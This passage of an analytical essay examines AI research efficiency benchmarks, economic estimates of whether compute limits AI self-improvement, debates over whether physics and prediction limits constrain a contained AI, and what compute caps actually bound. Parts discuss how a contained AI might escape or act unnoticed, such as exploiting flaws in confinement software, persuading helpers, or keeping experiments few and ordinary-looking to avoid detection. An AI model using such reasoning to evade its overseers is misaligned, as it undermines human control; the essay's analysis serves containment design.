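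In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured something close to tactical taste by giving AI models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model or expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task. At that ratio, a result that took the expert 100 GPU-hours would take the model about 43.

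Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would rise 16-fold in a year, but less than a year of data on eight tasks is a weak basis for a forecast. The comparison also has other limits:

- Compute caps also count the operations a model uses to think, which are not part of experimental compute. If thinking takes more compute than the better experiments save, total compute goes up.
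- With more experts, the best human attempts would probably have been better.
- The researchers had already chosen the tasks, so the test says little about whether models can pick worthwhile problems.

Models seem to do worse on that last skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Across 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing and an estimated 77 per cent agreement among humans. However, the benchmark measures agreement with people's opinions rather than how the research turned out, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points.

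### Can research effort replace compute?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. In AI research, the inputs are compute and research effort by people or AI. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ per cent. The higher σ is, the more easily the two inputs replace each other, and when σ is zero they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

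Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the output F from compute K and effort L:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and σ = 0.5, both exponents become −1, and the formula simplifies to

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, 0.5/L shrinks to zero and F approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so unlimited effort only doubles output. Output has no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(KL).

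| Research effort, with compute fixed at 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

The ceiling on output can be high. With equal weights and σ = 0.9, it is 512 times the starting output, so we couldn't rely on a shortage of compute to keep AI research slow. Whether compute is a tight limit depends on how far σ is below 1.

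Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the firms used far more of it per employee. In the simplest model, this gives σ = 2.58, so effort and compute replace each other easily.

Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages, even as the price of an operation fell. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra effort would be useless without more experiments.

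| Data | σ in the simple model | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The last row weakens the case for easy substitution, because changing how compute is priced moves the simple model's estimate below 1. By the formula above, with equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would limit output to a few hundred times its starting level. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the simple model were right, adding training compute to it shouldn't have changed the estimate so much.

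The second model has worse data. The researchers had no figures for most firms' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the model's close fit.

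These estimates matter most for the possibility that AI could improve itself rapidly without new chips. Better algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers on the same hardware, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, this process can run away only if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find. They think this condition is fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off the process. If σ is above 1, the process can run away as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

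Later economic models have not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds inference compute, training compute and human labour as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that different research tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

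All of these estimates come from years when people did nearly all of the research, so they are weak evidence about a system that is better than people at choosing experiments. Such a system would add research effort and also get more out of each unit of compute. In the example with σ = 0.5, if the same experiments needed 2.3 times less compute, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4.6. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a similar effect. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same compute covers 1,000 times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold this factor constant, assuming that AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. If that assumption is wrong, research could speed up on a fixed supply of compute even with σ close to zero.

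## The argument that the cost of physics limits a contained AI

However well an AI system chooses its experiments, it can't calculate everything it might want to know. Several writers have concluded that this limits what even a very intelligent system could do, especially one that can't run experiments itself. They put the argument in different ways, but it comes down to this:

1. To make a major change in the physical world, a system needs accurate predictions of what its actions will do.
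2. Some of those predictions take more computation than the system has.
3. Nothing else supplies the missing answers.
4. The system therefore has to experiment, which takes time, leads to mistakes and gives people a chance to notice.

Even if all of this is true, a contained system could still do harm, though more slowly and with a greater risk of being caught.

### Naam on diminishing returns

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014, later updated), the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against the idea that an AI could improve itself almost instantly. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since chemists started using computers in the 1950s, yet predicting how drugs act in the body is still hard. Exact quantum calculations are infeasible for more than a few electrons. Approximate ones run faster but may be wrong, which Naam calls an important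 caveat for an AI that relies on them to improve itself.

By Naam's account, the work in even the fastest approximations grows as N². If designing intelligence is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next would gain only 19 per cent, and the series would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence. These figures fit the formula

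Iₙ₊₁ = 2√Iₙ

where the team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2. The next AI is at 2√2, or 2.83, the one after that is at 3.36, and the sequence approaches 4. In the 2014 version, the successor had only 70 per cent of its designer's intelligence. Gwern, the pseudonymous writer of *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replied that this made no sense, because an AI could at least match itself by making a copy.

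The levelling off also depends on every generation having the same resources. If each one had ten times as much computing time and could do ten times the work with it, the formula would become 2√(10Iₙ) and the series would approach 40. Gwern objects to the assumption of fixed resources, but it is reasonable for a contained system under a compute cap. *Complexity no Bar to AI* addresses an AI confined to a single computer only with the question of how intelligent it could be if it can't get out. That is a weak answer, because the dispute is about whether intelligence is enough to get out.

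A bigger weakness is that Naam gives no evidence that designing intelligence is an N² problem. Naam only draws an analogy with chemistry, where the work for the machine-learned potentials described earlier now grows in proportion to the number of atoms. Naam's other example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet has never achieved ever-faster improvement. But Naam says that the time between doublings stayed roughly constant, which is exponential growth and much faster than the formula allows.

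### titotal on plans that must work first time

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal applied the argument to physical action. Titotal grants that an AI that can read the internet can look up every law of physics it needs, but argues that the difficulty is in solving the equations. The main example is the band gap, which no method can reliably predict to within 1 per cent for every material.

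titotal calls a step in a plan "incomputable" if an AI couldn't carry it out in the first few attempts with almost no experiments. This is a practical standard, unrelated to undecidability. It is also a demanding one for a plan with many steps. If ten steps must all work and each has a 90 per cent chance of working first time, the whole plan succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. If the system can try each step twice, and the attempts are independent, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. A little experimenting can therefore make up for a lot of bad prediction.

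But someone has to obtain equipment for an experiment, set it up and work out what went wrong, and an error may be impossible to undo. titotal considers discovery the most important risk, because any test could expose a system that has to work in secret. titotal suggests that watching for such experiments, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, could be a valuable safety measure.

### A fact that nobody observed

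titotal also describes an AI that chats with an employee for a week and then gets one guess at the employee's password. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible strings of ten lower-case letters and digits, but people choose some far more often than others, and the chat would reveal things like the employee's age and native language. To do much better, titotal argues, the AI would have to model the employee's brain, which has at least 2^(1,000,000,000) possible states even in a very crude model.

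That number is as poor a guide to the difficulty of prediction as Levinthal's count of protein shapes. People often guess what others are thinking without searching through their possible brain states. One commenter on titotal's essay reported trying to guess about ten passwords and getting two right on the first try.

A variation on the example is much stronger. Suppose the AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The family adopted the cat from a stranger, who had named it. Let X be the name and D everything the AI has observed. For any calculation f that uses only D,

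I(X; f(D)) ≤ I(X; D)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If nothing the employee wrote has any connection with the stranger's taste in names, the chat is useless for this purpose, however much computation the AI spends on it. It can still use what it knows about cats in general. If the most popular name belongs to 2 per cent of cats, the AI's one guess will be right 2 per cent of the time, whether it runs on a laptop or on every computer in the world.

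This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about hard problems, and no better algorithm can remove it. It applies to physical objects too. Someone who could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly still couldn't calculate the band gap of a particular lump of silicon without knowing its impurities and temperature. But a single observation can remove the limit, such as the employee's answer when the AI asks what the cat was called.

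### Heninger on pinball

Chaos puts a different limit on prediction. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers an idealised ball bouncing among three round disks of radius R, with a gap of at least L between them. If the ball's path passes a distance b from the centre of a disk, it strikes at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path changes that angle by db / (R cos θ), and the bounce doubles the change in direction. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown to at least

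2L × db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L / R) × db

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is enough to miss a disk. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from doing much better, so no intelligence can predict more than about 12 bounces. Someone who can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine.

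Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some tasks leave little room to improve on human ability, although people often assume that nearly every task leaves a lot. Some of these tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, and others are so hard that nobody could ever do them well. Averages can still be predictable in a chaotic system, as they are for weather, but in some systems the averages themselves change chaotically.

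Heninger and Johnson apply this argument to people as well. Their *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that small differences in the activity of neurons typically grow severalfold within about a second when the neurons behave chaotically. If so, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original wherever its activity is chaotic. They infer that an AI may find it harder to manipulate people than many expect, because it couldn't test its words on an accurate simulation of the listener.

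This is reassuring only about manipulation that relies on simulating a brain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that plenty of people are good at manipulating others without being able to do that. Another commenter suggested that if chaos in the brain makes an influence wear off unless the manipulator keeps renewing it, time away from the system might be enough to recover.

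### Does a system need accurate predictions?

Heninger's own example is a problem for the first premise. Professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that return it safely, instead of predicting 12 bounces. In a comment on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Gwern argued that the physics therefore doesn't limit a player's score, and that control can replace prediction. Fusion reactors, for example, hold unstable plasma in place with fast, fairly simple feedback.

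Control makes a large difference in the pinball example. Suppose a player can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce. Each bounce increases the error fivefold, to half a millimetre, and the player's correction brings it back to a tenth. The ball stays on its intended path for as long as the player keeps correcting it. Without corrections, even a player with atomic precision loses track of the ball after 12 bounces.

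This is a good reply to a claim about superintelligence in general, but it is much weaker for a contained system. Feedback requires a sensor, a way of acting and an open connection between them, and containment is meant to withhold all three. A system that can only give advice would need people to make the corrections. They might be willing to, but they could then also see what was going on.

A system can also avoid hard predictions by choosing designs that don't depend on them. An engineer whose estimate of a cable's strength may be off by 5 per cent can make the cable 10 per cent stronger. AI Impacts notes that designers tend to avoid chaos because predictable parts are easier to plan with. But margins don't help much when it's unclear whether something will work at all. A chemist who doesn't know which compound a reaction will produce can't solve the problem by adding 10 per cent more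 of the ingredients.

Others point out that an AI only has to be better than its opponents. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots wouldn't need to solve every hard problem efficiently to defeat humanity. They'd "merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb. The essay adds that small advantages build up. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of 3358, and the highest rating Magnus Carlsen had reached was 2882. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of

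1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94

per game. Ignoring draws, it would win 94 per cent of single games and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

Heninger and Johnson's critics similarly argue that an AI can fall short of omniscience without being close to human ability. One imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. It couldn't predict the weather a month ahead, but it would be far more capable than humanity. AI Impacts largely agrees, conceding that chaos may narrow the gap between people and an advanced AI without bringing it close to zero.

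Chess players start with equal pieces, though. Another commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* observed that even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. People outside a contained system start with a similar advantage because they control the laboratories, the factories and the power switch. Someone replied that AI companies are giving such advantages to their systems. That criticism is fair, but it also suggests that containment could work if the companies stopped.

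The most serious objection to the first premise is that an AI needs only one workable route. titotal put the chance that at least one step of a particular scenario was incomputable at above 99 per cent, but ruling out one route is little evidence against the others. Some need no difficult physics, such as finding a flaw in the software that confines the system or persuading someone to help. Gwern compares this to computer security, where attackers usually get past strong encryption by exploiting flaws in the equipment or mistakes by the people around it, rather than by solving the mathematical problem.

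titotal replied that "the AI would think of something else" is an answer to every possible refutation, so anyone who claims that a workable route exists ought to show it. That is reasonable if the question is how likely a disaster is. But an operator who wants to rely on a compute cap for safety is making a claim too, namely that no route is open, and can't support it by ruling out one scenario. titotal accepts part of this, writing that the analysis doesn't show that taking over the world is incomputable and that other scenarios need the same scrutiny.

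### Is the computation out of reach?

The evidence on the second premise varies from question to question, and much of it is in the earlier sections. Some people still defend the premise in general terms. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on an investment firm's site, argues that problems such as the travelling salesman problem limit any AI, because the theorems about their difficulty hold however smart the AI is. It suggests building barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

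This is sensible engineering advice if the problem really is hard and the rest of the lock is sound. It is much less convincing as a description of nature, because the theorems Pebblebed relies on concern worst cases. titotal mentions a method guaranteed to find a travelling salesman's route within 50 per cent of the shortest, but the 1.9-million-city tour mentioned earlier was a thousand times closer to the shortest than that guarantee requires. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also points out that hardness theorems ignore constant factors, so two solvers can differ enormously in speed even when the same theorem applies to both.

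Commenters on titotal's essay pointed to AlphaFold, which had succeeded at a problem that many people thought would need an impossible amount of computation. titotal answered that this showed only that the limit for proteins was higher than people had believed, that problems in different fields needn't be equally difficult, and that AlphaFold's accuracy was closer to 90 per cent than to 99.9. Another commenter added that the band gap depends more directly on quantum mechanics, while a classical approximation is often good enough for a protein.

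These are good reasons not to expect an AlphaFold for every problem, but they don't show that any other particular problem has no equivalent. There is no doubt a hard mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, as titotal says, but nobody knows where it lies. One commenter asked whether physicists would still be using the GW method in a century. The random-sampling version of GW described earlier, which needs far less computation for large systems, has existed since 2014, so the running times titotal gave in 2023 were never a hard limit.

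Chaos supports the second premise better, because the pinball result holds for every algorithm, but that result covers only particular predictions. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos prove too much, since they would apply equally to people, who still make plans in a chaotic world. The essay argues that what matters is how much predictable structure people have yet to find, and that there is no particular reason to think little is left.

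The comparison with people is flawed, however, because human engineers succeed in a chaotic world largely by testing things. Their success shows that chaos doesn't prevent planning, but not that anyone could do the same without experiments.

### Can anything else supply the answers?

The third premise gets less attention than the second, although it is easier to refute. A system that can't calculate an answer may be able to look it up. titotal points out that an AI would already have the results of every published experiment, but argues that they still wouldn't be enough. That is plausible for a machine unlike anything people have built, but less so for a small change to something they have already tested thoroughly.

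The premise also fails because a contained system with a copy of an emulator benefits from experiments and simulations that it could never run itself. However, a new kind of machine is likely to fall outside the emulator's training data.

A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* used vaccines to argue that intelligence alone can accomplish a lot. People can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, although testing, manufacturing and approving it may take a year or more. The example supports both sides. The design is quick because it draws on decades of laboratory work, which suggests that past experiments can replace much new calculation. But the vaccine still needs trials, because nobody can tell from the design whether it works or is safe.

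### Yudkowsky's view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks physics gives people very little protection. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he describes a "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI could defeat humanity. It relies on the AI being able to design working molecular machinery with little trial and error. He calls it a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to find something better. He also recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized computers, an objection he has heard less often since AlphaFold 2.

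That is a fair point against those critics, but it doesn't extend to molecular machinery. Structure predictors are less reliable for altered proteins, and designing a new machine also requires information about motion, electrical behaviour and surroundings that a predicted structure doesn't provide. titotal chose this scenario because Yudkowsky presents it as a minimum, and reasons that if the example Yudkowsky finds most convincing is intractable, perhaps they all are. A commenter objected that "perhaps" falls far short of "impossible".

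Yudkowsky's more recent position makes more allowance for experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, grants that minds thinking a thousand times faster than humanity wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster, and no car could make it more than three times faster.

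According to the supplement's reply, intelligence also shortens the time spent on experiments, because a cleverer researcher learns more from each one and can run more of them at once. The two sides are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Both now expect a system to need some experiments, but they disagree about how many and whether anyone would notice.

### How many experiments, and who would notice?

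titotal describes how researchers in his field search for materials. They use a rough calculation to discard most of the candidates, then a better one on the survivors, and make only the last few in a laboratory. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidates would work. Someone who tested them in random order would need about 909 experiments on average to find the first. Now suppose an emulator correctly passes 90 per cent of the good candidates and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 9 good candidates among about 509, and the average falls to about 51 experiments.

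An emulator like this would greatly help a laboratory, but a plan that allows only one attempt would almost certainly fail, because a candidate picked from the emulator's list has less than a 2 per cent chance of working. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, the emulator could pass only one of the 9,990 bad candidates, an error rate of 0.01 per cent instead of 5. Predictions must therefore be far more accurate to remove the last few experiments than to remove the first few hundred.

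In the same example, better predictions reduce the risk of discovery. If each experiment has a 1 per cent chance of alerting somebody, 909 experiments will almost certainly alert somebody, while 51 have about a 40 per cent chance of doing so and ten have less than a 10 per cent chance. Running the tests in parallel saves time, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their supplement, but it doesn't make them less noticeable.

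The risk also depends on how closely people scrutinize the experiments an AI proposes. An experiment that resembles ordinary research may attract no attention, and someone who runs it on an AI's advice may not know its purpose. titotal's argument is strongest when a contained system has to request every test and a competent person reviews the requests. It is weak if the system has its own laboratory or if its operators routinely approve whatever it suggests.

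### The premise that carries the weight

I think the third premise decides how much protection the argument gives, although most of the debate has been about whether the computation is possible. The second premise is true of many questions, including some that matter a lot for building new things. But that means only that a system can't calculate the answer. Someone else may already have measured it, an emulator may contain a good approximation, or a helpful employee may run the test.

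The first premise is false as a general claim, because some ways of causing serious harm don't require new physics. It is more reasonable for technology that nobody has built before, which Yudkowsky's scenario depends on. titotal argues more convincingly than Yudkowsky about whether such technology would work the first time. The fourth premise follows from the others, but how much safety it provides depends on how many experiments are left and how closely people watch them.

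The cat's name is a better model for containment than the band gap because no method will ever produce the name from unrelated information, whereas a cleverer method might one day make the band gap easy to calculate. But the protection ends as soon as somebody mentions the name.

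## What a compute cap does and does not bound inside a contained system

A compute cap on a contained system could apply to total operations, operations per second, running time, memory or the number of copies that run at once, and each of these caps restricts something different.

A cap on total operations limits a system's total computation, however the system divides it between copies or spreads it over time. A system with a budget of 10²¹ FLOP can use it for one long calculation or a thousand short ones.

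A cap on speed delays a computation but does not prevent it. A system capped at 10¹⁵ operations per second can perform about 3 × 10²² operations in a year and ten times as many in a decade.

A cap on running time restricts calculations whose steps must run in order. With a million processors and 30 days, a system could run a million separate simulations of a small protein, but none could cover much more simulated time than a single processor could manage. The German university computing centre NHR@FAU benchmarks such simulations on one GPU at a time, because in its earlier tests several GPUs didn't speed up a single run enough to be worthwhile (NHR@FAU, 2025). Purpose-built machines such as Anton can simulate longer periods in the same running time.

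A memory cap limits the size of the model and how much data it can hold while running. A network with 10¹¹ parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, while the H100, a widely used AI processor from NVIDIA, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces the total to 50 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. The protein emulator BioEmu2 keeps a table with 256 numbers for every pair of residues, so doubling the length of a protein quadruples the size of the table. Gastegger and colleagues say it supports proteins of up to about 16,000 residues, and they spread the work over 16 processors. At that length, the table would take about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

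A limit on copies restricts how many tasks the system can work on at once. This matters a good deal because of the way processors run language models, even though a single fast copy can still work through tasks in turn.

### One processor for 30 days

Suppose a contained system has one processor that performs 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, about the rate NVIDIA gives for matrix multiplication on the H100. In thirty days (2,592,000 seconds), the system can perform 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Some language models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. A model with 10¹¹ active parameters, at about two operations each, uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the system can process about 13 billion tokens in thirty days.

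Real systems fall well short of this. *Inference economics of language models* (2025), which models the trade-off between the speed and cost of generating text, uses an example in which the hardware does 15 per cent of the arithmetic it could do. At that rate, the system would generate about 2 billion tokens in the month.

Much of the shortfall comes from moving data. To write one token, the processor has to read every active parameter from memory, a total of 50 gigabytes in the 4-bit version. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second, according to NHR@FAU's *GROMACS 2024.1 on brand new GPGPUs* (2024), so each reading takes about 15 milliseconds. One copy using the ordinary method can therefore write at most 67 tokens per second, or 174 million in the month.

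The operator gets more out of the processor by running many copies together, because each time the processor reads the parameters, it produces one token for every copy. Reaching 13 billion tokens would take about 75 copies. Limiting the system to one copy would cut its writing by a factor of about 75 without changing the cap on operations. It would reduce reading less, because a processor can take in many tokens of a supplied text at once.

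The same month is enough to generate millions of protein structures with an existing emulator. Noé reports in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with BioEmu* that BioEmu generates thousands of independent structures per hour on one GPU, and the month has 720 hours.

New simulation is much slower. NHR@FAU simulated a small enzyme in water, a system of 23,558 atoms, at about 1.1 microseconds per day on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip. At one microsecond per day, the 200 milliseconds of simulation behind BioEmu would take a single processor about 550 years. Larger systems take longer. For a protein in water, a system of 170,320 atoms, NHR@FAU measured 0.2 microseconds per day on an H100. At that rate, 200 milliseconds would take about 2,700 years.

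| Use of the whole month | Amount |
|---|---|
| Text from a model with 10¹¹ active parameters | Up to 13 billion tokens |
| Protein structures from BioEmu | Millions |
| Training UMA, the emulator of atomic forces, on data already supplied | About a quarter of the main stage |
| New simulation of a small protein | About 30 microseconds |
| Repeating BioEmu's training simulations | 0.015 per cent of them |
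| Trying every possible key, at 1,000 operations each | Keys of up to 61 bits |

These figures treat the cap as a month of processor time. A cap that counted only the operations performed would allow more simulation, because GROMACS, a standard program for molecular dynamics, can't use the matrix units that give the H100 its advertised speed. The general-purpose cores it does use perform at most about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second. A budget of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP would therefore allow at least 15 months of simulation instead of one. That is still a small fraction of what BioEmu's developers used, but it means the wording of the rule greatly affects how much simulation is allowed.

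A compute cap restricts new simulation, training and brute-force search far more than it restricts the use of knowledge already stored in the system's weights or supplied tools. If the operator cut computing time from a month to 43 minutes, about a thousandth as long, the system could still generate up to 13 million tokens or predict more than a thousand protein structures, but it could simulate only 30 nanoseconds of a new protein's motion.

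### What more tokens buy

A language model can also use extra operations to get better answers from the same weights, by reasoning for longer, trying a different approach or checking its work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by testing up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. On five of the sets, six models made ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, the model was told after each answer whether it was right or, for medical advice, how well it had scored.

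The table compares the number of tokens that evaluators usually allow with the larger number allowed in these tests. Its last column shows the results of splitting the same total across ten short attempts instead of using it all in one long one.

| Tasks | Usual and tested budgets (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Success with one attempt, then with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 42%, 61% |
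| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 63%, 65% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 66%, 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 67%, 70% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 50%, 78% |

The gains in the third column come from very different increases in budget. On the two software sets, the budget less than doubled, so the small gains there are weak evidence about the effect of a tight cap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study, reports in *More compute, more capability* that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two sets by about 25 per cent. Performance on HealthBench plateaued much more clearly, since 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12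 problems.

The last column makes the ten short attempts look better than they would in practice unless somebody can pick out the good answer, because it counts a success if any of the ten is right (for HealthBench, if any scores above the median). Picking out the good answer is easy when a program can test the answers, but it may be the hardest part of giving medical advice.

On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when the total reached at least 23 million tokens, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. On the expert questions, ten attempts did better once the total reached about 219,000. An operator worried about long projects would therefore do better to limit how long each copy can work than how many copies run, as long as one copy can't pass its notes to the next. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models gain less from splitting the tokens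 across attempts, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did worse with ten attempts than with one.

AISI also measures the effect in hours of human work. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One of AISI's longer tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

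AISI gives order-of-magnitude figures for the tokens a task needs: thousands if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. These figures rise faster with task length than AISI's fitted curve, in which a task ten times longer needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

By these measures, one processor for a month is not a tight cap. Thirteen billion tokens would cover 260 attempts at 50 million tokens each, or 13 runs of a billion tokens, the most that one model used on MirrorCode. In that test, from the research group Epoch AI, a model rebuilds an existing program, a task that would take an engineer weeks. At 15 per cent utilisation, the month would still cover 39 of the shorter attempts or nearly two of the billion-token runs.

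Model size could change these numbers a lot. With 10¹² active parameters, every figure would be ten times smaller. On the other hand, the token budgets in these tests count all the text a model reads, including earlier text reread at each turn, and a server can store much of the computation for that earlier text instead of repeating it.

### The same cap with a newer model

Each generation of models also does more with the same number of tokens. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cybersecurity suite with only 2.5 million tokens, well above the trend for earlier models. The longest task in that suite would take a person 12 hours, so the tests couldn't measure how these models do on longer tasks, and the 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens is probably an extrapolation.

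Small models are also catching up with earlier large ones, which weakens a memory cap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year, and that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Some of that fall may come from competition between sellers rather than from less computation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that the trend will continue, with smaller and cheaper models quickly matching today's best.

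AI progress outside a contained system doesn't by itself make the system more capable, because its weights stay the same until somebody replaces them or the system retrains itself within its compute budget. But an operator who installs a new model every year under the same cap allows more capability every year. Tests of the old model under that cap provide little evidence about what the new one can do.

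### Slower work and time to review it

A compute cap means fewer copies of the AI, slower work and less output for people to check. These benefits are easier to estimate than a cap's effect on physical simulation, and they support a cap even if simulation takes little compute.

Suppose a reviewer reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, and a token is about three quarters of a word. The reviewer would read about 3.4 million tokens in 30 days. Reading everything the processor in the example could write in that time would take about 3,800 reviewers. If the operator allowed only one copy, writing 67 tokens per second, it would take about 50 reviewers. A single reviewer could keep up with a system that wrote 1.3 tokens per second.

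A cap meant to let people read everything would therefore have to allow thousands of times less compute than one processor provides, and even one processor is far too little to repeat BioEmu's training simulations. Operators can read samples, or have other AI systems choose the passages that need attention, but either method can miss the passage that matters. Unlike a limit based on physics, a cap on the number of tokens written limits how much there is to read however clever the system's methods are, though it doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will understand it.

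Slowness also gives people time to notice a mistake or change their minds. If a task takes a system a month instead of an hour, they have a month to do so, but this only helps if somebody is watching during that time.

### A bound that depends on unknown algorithms

A cap rules out a result only if every way of getting it takes more operations than the cap allows, and for most problems nobody knows the best method. Code-breaking shows how large the uncertainty can be. At 1,000 operations per key, the processor in the example would need about 10²⁰ months to try every 128-bit key. An attack on HAWK halved the strength of its keys, measured in bits. If a similar attack reduced the 128-bit key's strength to 64 bits, the same processor under the same cap would need about seven months.

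A contained system can't change its hardware, but it may be able to write faster code, and small improvements add up. If they made its simulations ten times faster, the 30 microseconds in the example would become 300, which is still only 0.15 per cent of what BioEmu's developers used.

If a system fails at a task under a compute cap, that shows only that the methods it tried needed too much compute or didn't work. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used simple techniques that a determined developer could improve on. They recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of compute budgets. An operator could use this approach to add a safety margin, by testing the system with 10 or 100 times the compute that the cap will allow. If the system still fails, a moderate improvement in efficiency is less likely to let it succeed under the cap,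 though a margin of 100 would not have helped against the attack on HAWK.

### Limits on data, tools and experiments

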